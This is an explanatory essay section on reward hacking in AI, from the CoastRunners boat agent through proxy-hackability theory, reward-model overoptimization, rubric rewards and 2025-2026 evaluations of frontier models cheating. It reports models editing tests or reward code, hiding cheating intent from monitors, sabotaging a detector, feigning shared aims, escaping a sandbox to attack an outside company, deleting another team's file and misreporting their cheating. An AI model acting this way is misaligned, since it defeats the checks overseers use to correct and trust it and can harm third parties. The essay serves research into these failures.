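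In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. His argument is based on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep updating its approximations (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

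Suppose demand averages 10 in winter and 30 in summer, and an agent can store only one number as its forecast. The best fixed forecast is 20, which is wrong by 10 in both seasons. An agent that keeps learning can move close to 10 each winter and 30 each summer. To do this, it must keep its step sizes from shrinking to zero, even though the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires them to shrink.

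Sutton's proposed design, OaK, learns a model of the world and plans with it, like Dyna. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists OaK's special features: all its parts learn continually, each weight has its own step size, which the system also learns, and the agent keeps forming new abstractions of states and of time. A major obstacle, which Sutton calls "totally curable", is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new erases what a network had already learned.

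He also objects to training on synthetic data, meaning text or experience that a model or simulator produces. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…* (2026) observes that this objection is weakest for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. It also describes the opposing view of AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares language models to ghosts distilled from human writing and considers improving them a legitimate path.

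In a longer reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argued that imitating people gives reinforcement learning a useful starting point. AlphaGo surpassed human players after training on human games, although AlphaZero later did better without them. Models trained by reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written whole applications, and he thought they could not have done so without pretraining. He also suggested that developers could add continual learning to language models, for example by letting a model decide when to fine-tune itself.

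The pretraining experiments support Patel's argument about the starting point, since reinforcement learning achieved little from a weak one. They do not show that a model can do without learning after release, and Patel counts the lack of continual learning and the enormous need for data as real gaps. He also expects that if language models reach human-level intelligence first, the systems they build will follow Sutton's vision. Oak Lab's system is still only a plan. The lab hopes to build, within five to ten years, a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

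Continual learning would also make testing harder, because the weights would keep changing after release and a developer can't test in advance what a system will learn. Engineers had the same problem with adaptive controllers.

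## When maximising the reward defeats the purpose, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players. The bicycle agent of 1998 had also gone round in circles, but its designers had invented a reward for progress, whereas Clark and Amodei used the game's own score.

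### Three faults

Researchers say an agent is "reward hacking" when it gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The term covers two faults, and people often confuse both with a third. The factory machine can illustrate all three.

| Fault | Example | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| the reward states the wrong goal | a bonus of 20 per repair makes it best to repair the machine at every step | high |
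| the agent can tamper with the measurement | the agent edits the log so that every step counts as a successful run | high |
| the agent learns an aim that fails elsewhere | a red lamp always lit up when the training machine was worn, so the agent waits for the lamp, but the next machine has none | high in training, low afterwards |

In a well-known case of the third fault, an agent received a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. The reward was correct throughout, so a designer who measured it in the new levels would have noticed the failure. With the other two faults, the measured reward stays high despite the failure.

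The first two faults are harder to separate. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of hacking, because a reward could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects. The distinction still matters to an engineer, who can often protect a log without changing the reward.

### When is a proxy safe?

Designers usually optimise a proxy, a reward that stands in for what they really want. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its return under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

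$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

An agent that switches from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then improves its score and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. Then no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth less to the owner, so the proxy and the owner's true reward are a hackable pair.

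Even the safe proxy fails if the robot is allowed to act at random. Always cleaning just the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner, and cleaning just the attic half the time is worth 0.5, but the proxy gives the first policy 0 and the second 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general rule. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them rates all policies equally. A return is a sum of rewards weighted by the discounted counts of each action, as in the dual linear program, so each return rises fastest when these counts change in one particular direction. If the two directions differ, some small change in the counts raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not prevent this.

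Safe proxies do exist when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, as the robot did before it could act at random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by adding the condition that the policies' counts must not all lie on one line. It also extends the theory to agents that plan with a learned model of the environment. The impossibility result still holds for these agents, but the guarantee for finite lists does not.

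This definition is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never move from one to the other and the loss would be tiny. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. So a designer also needs to know how far a proxy can be optimised before reward hacking occurs.

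### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the large reward model's score, which they treated as the true quality.

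They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model rates highest. In both cases, true quality rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

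with different constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so we can see what the first curve implies. The table uses the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| $d$ | Answers drawn, $n$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 148 | 1 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher peak quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

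Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 4 points above the mean on the proxy then average 2 points above the mean in true quality. The designer gets half the expected gain, but more optimisation always helps. A fall requires another kind of error, such as those a reward model makes on answers unlike any in its training data.

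These experiments used GPT-3 models and an artificial judge, but later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods like direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Penalising long answers did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

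### Rubrics that pay for cheap criteria

By 2026 developers were also using reinforcement learning for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. A language model judges each answer against a checklist, or rubric, and the reward is usually the weighted share of the criteria it meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how this can fail. A correct decision about whether a patient needs an ambulance may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to write. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails to say the patient needs an ambulance can still score 90%.

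The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's results on medical questions. Coverage is the score on the detailed rubric criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| trained on the weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

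The model trained on the weighted sum answered a question about a baby with a fever in more than 10,000 characters, and its answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The problem was predictable before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming one more specific item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

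Cutting the answers' length by 42% did not change their appropriateness, so length was not the cause. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only once the model had stopped learning. Grouping the criteria recovered a third of the loss. Their wording stayed the same, but a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. The method in the last row of the table also rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

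Even that method left appropriateness well below the untrained model's level, though another language model, rather than a doctor, judged the answers. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. They almost always preferred the trained model for creative and other writing, so a weighted sum is not always harmful. It does the most harm when one decision matters more than the rest of the answer.

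### Cheating by capable agents

Automatic tests avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but an agent can tamper with them. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that learned, while training on coding tasks, to end a program with a success code before the tests could run. A weaker model caught 95% of such hacks when it read the reasoning model's written reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. The team then penalised the model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough training, the model stopped revealing this intention in its reasoning but continued to cheat.

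Released models from several developers have also cheated by exploiting bugs in scoring code instead of solving the task, according to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does not think the models misunderstood the task, because they disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

*EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat by editing the tests or writing in the expected answers. A language model judge detected clear cases very well, and extra hidden tests improved detection little. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) log which files an agent opens and changes to distinguish altering the score from looking up the answers. Looking up answers can inflate results considerably. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that scores fell by about 15% when testers blocked access to a website that hosted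 many of the answers.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, without leaving the permitted area. All five models sometimes broke the rules. Over 475 runs per model, three OpenAI models did so in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and two Anthropic models in 9.1% and 7.8% (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). These rates are lower bounds, because the automatic monitor could miss attempts. A set-up mistake made one task impossible. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model working on that task ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing system.

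AISI also found that asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable. They did not always admit to cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, covers more ordinary work. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up disk space and deleted a file that another team was using.

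| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order among the best models is uncertain, since the range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. These rates are not comparable with AISI's because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

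It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. NIST cites an experiment with impossible versions of coding benchmarks in which more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear trend. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls the evidence mixed but finds that cheating becomes more sophisticated as models become more capable. Some of the newest models cheat at low rates, which suggests that training matters more than capability. A low rate can also hide rare but serious cases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

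### From cheating to other misconduct

In 2024 Anthropic found that a model trained on tasks it could game occasionally went on to tamper with its own reward. The training tasks allowed increasingly serious kinds of gaming, starting with flattery. Anthropic then tested the model on a new task that let it edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model without this training never edited the code in 100,000 attempts.

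In a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks where such cheating was possible. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

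Further training on human preferences only partly fixed this. The Decoder reports that the model then behaved well in conversations but not in programming tasks. Inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misconduct did not appear.

The researchers deliberately supplied the hacks and kept tasks they knew to be vulnerable, so the study shows that cheating can spread, but not how often it does in ordinary training. Anthropic published further research in August 2026. According to Faisal's summary, models that had learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment.

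### Does the reward become the aim?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner argued that training an agent on a reward does not imply that the agent will want the reward. In his view, reward is best understood as a force that shapes a policy. In REINFORCE, for example, the return only determines how much more likely each action becomes. The policy need not contain any representation of the reward, and it receives no reward after training. MENACE, the matchbox machine, learned to win without any representation of the beads used to reward it.

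Turner concluded from this that if an agent never tries to seize control of its reward signal in training, no update will make it more likely to do so, however large the reward would have been. The agent will have learned whatever did earn rewards, such as picking up rubbish. The argument is weaker for agents that search for actions with a high predicted reward, as AlphaZero does, because maximising reward is part of how they choose.

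The coin agent is evidence for Turner's view, since it learned to run to the right and not to seek its reward. Inoculation prompting is too. The reward and the cheating were the same with and without the prompt, but the resulting models behaved differently in other situations, so the reward alone cannot have determined what they learned. Cheating also doesn't prove that a model is pursuing reward, because the model may have learned to skip difficult tests out of habit, without taking the grader into account.

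Telling whether a model is aiming for reward or acting from habit requires changing what it believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this for OpenAI and the research group Apollo in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward a certain coding style while users, say, prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" is 40 percentage points.

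They measured this gap at several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow during the run, while the influence of other authorities changed little. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool that the task required, and whether it kept its promise depended partly on that belief. As a check, they applied the method to an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

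So reward, or at least a grader's approval, can become something that a model pursues. Turner claimed only that this need not happen, and that claim still holds. But developers can't assume from his argument that it won't happen. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its weights. The two would behave alike in this test but might behave differently when nobody was grading them.

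### What the remedies change

Some remedies change the reward. One grouped the rubric criteria, and Anthropic is fixing or removing training tasks that reward misbehaviour. Such changes address the cause when the designer knows what is wrong, but the new reward is still a proxy, so the theorem about hackable pairs still applies. Penalising detected cheating adds another proxy, the detector, and OpenAI's experiment shows that a model can learn to satisfy the detector too.

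Others limit the amount of optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty made true quality settle earlier but did not improve it at any given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early. A developer needs an independent measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements, to know when to stop. Stopping early also helps only if the proxy is a good guide at first, so it would not have taught the boat to finish the race.

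A third group adds constraints, such as tests that the agent cannot edit or a network that it cannot leave. These work best against tampering. AISI's secure design kept the model out of its testing system, although the model still tried to get in. Constraints cover only what someone has thought of, just as Doyle's cost function lacked a stability margin. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a network meant to contain them. An instruction not to cheat is a weaker constraint, because nothing enforces it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in realistic tasks to test whether such instructions also prevent hacks that they do not mention.

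None of these three changes is enough when an agent learns the wrong aim from a correct reward. The coin agent needed levels with the coin in other places, so that running to the right was no longer rewarded. Inoculation prompting similarly keeps the same reward but changes what the model learns from it. With a language model, however, the developer may not know which wrong aim to look for. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release did not reveal how severely some of its models misbehaved. It has since added a hacking task with no permitted solution, like the one AISI created by accident.
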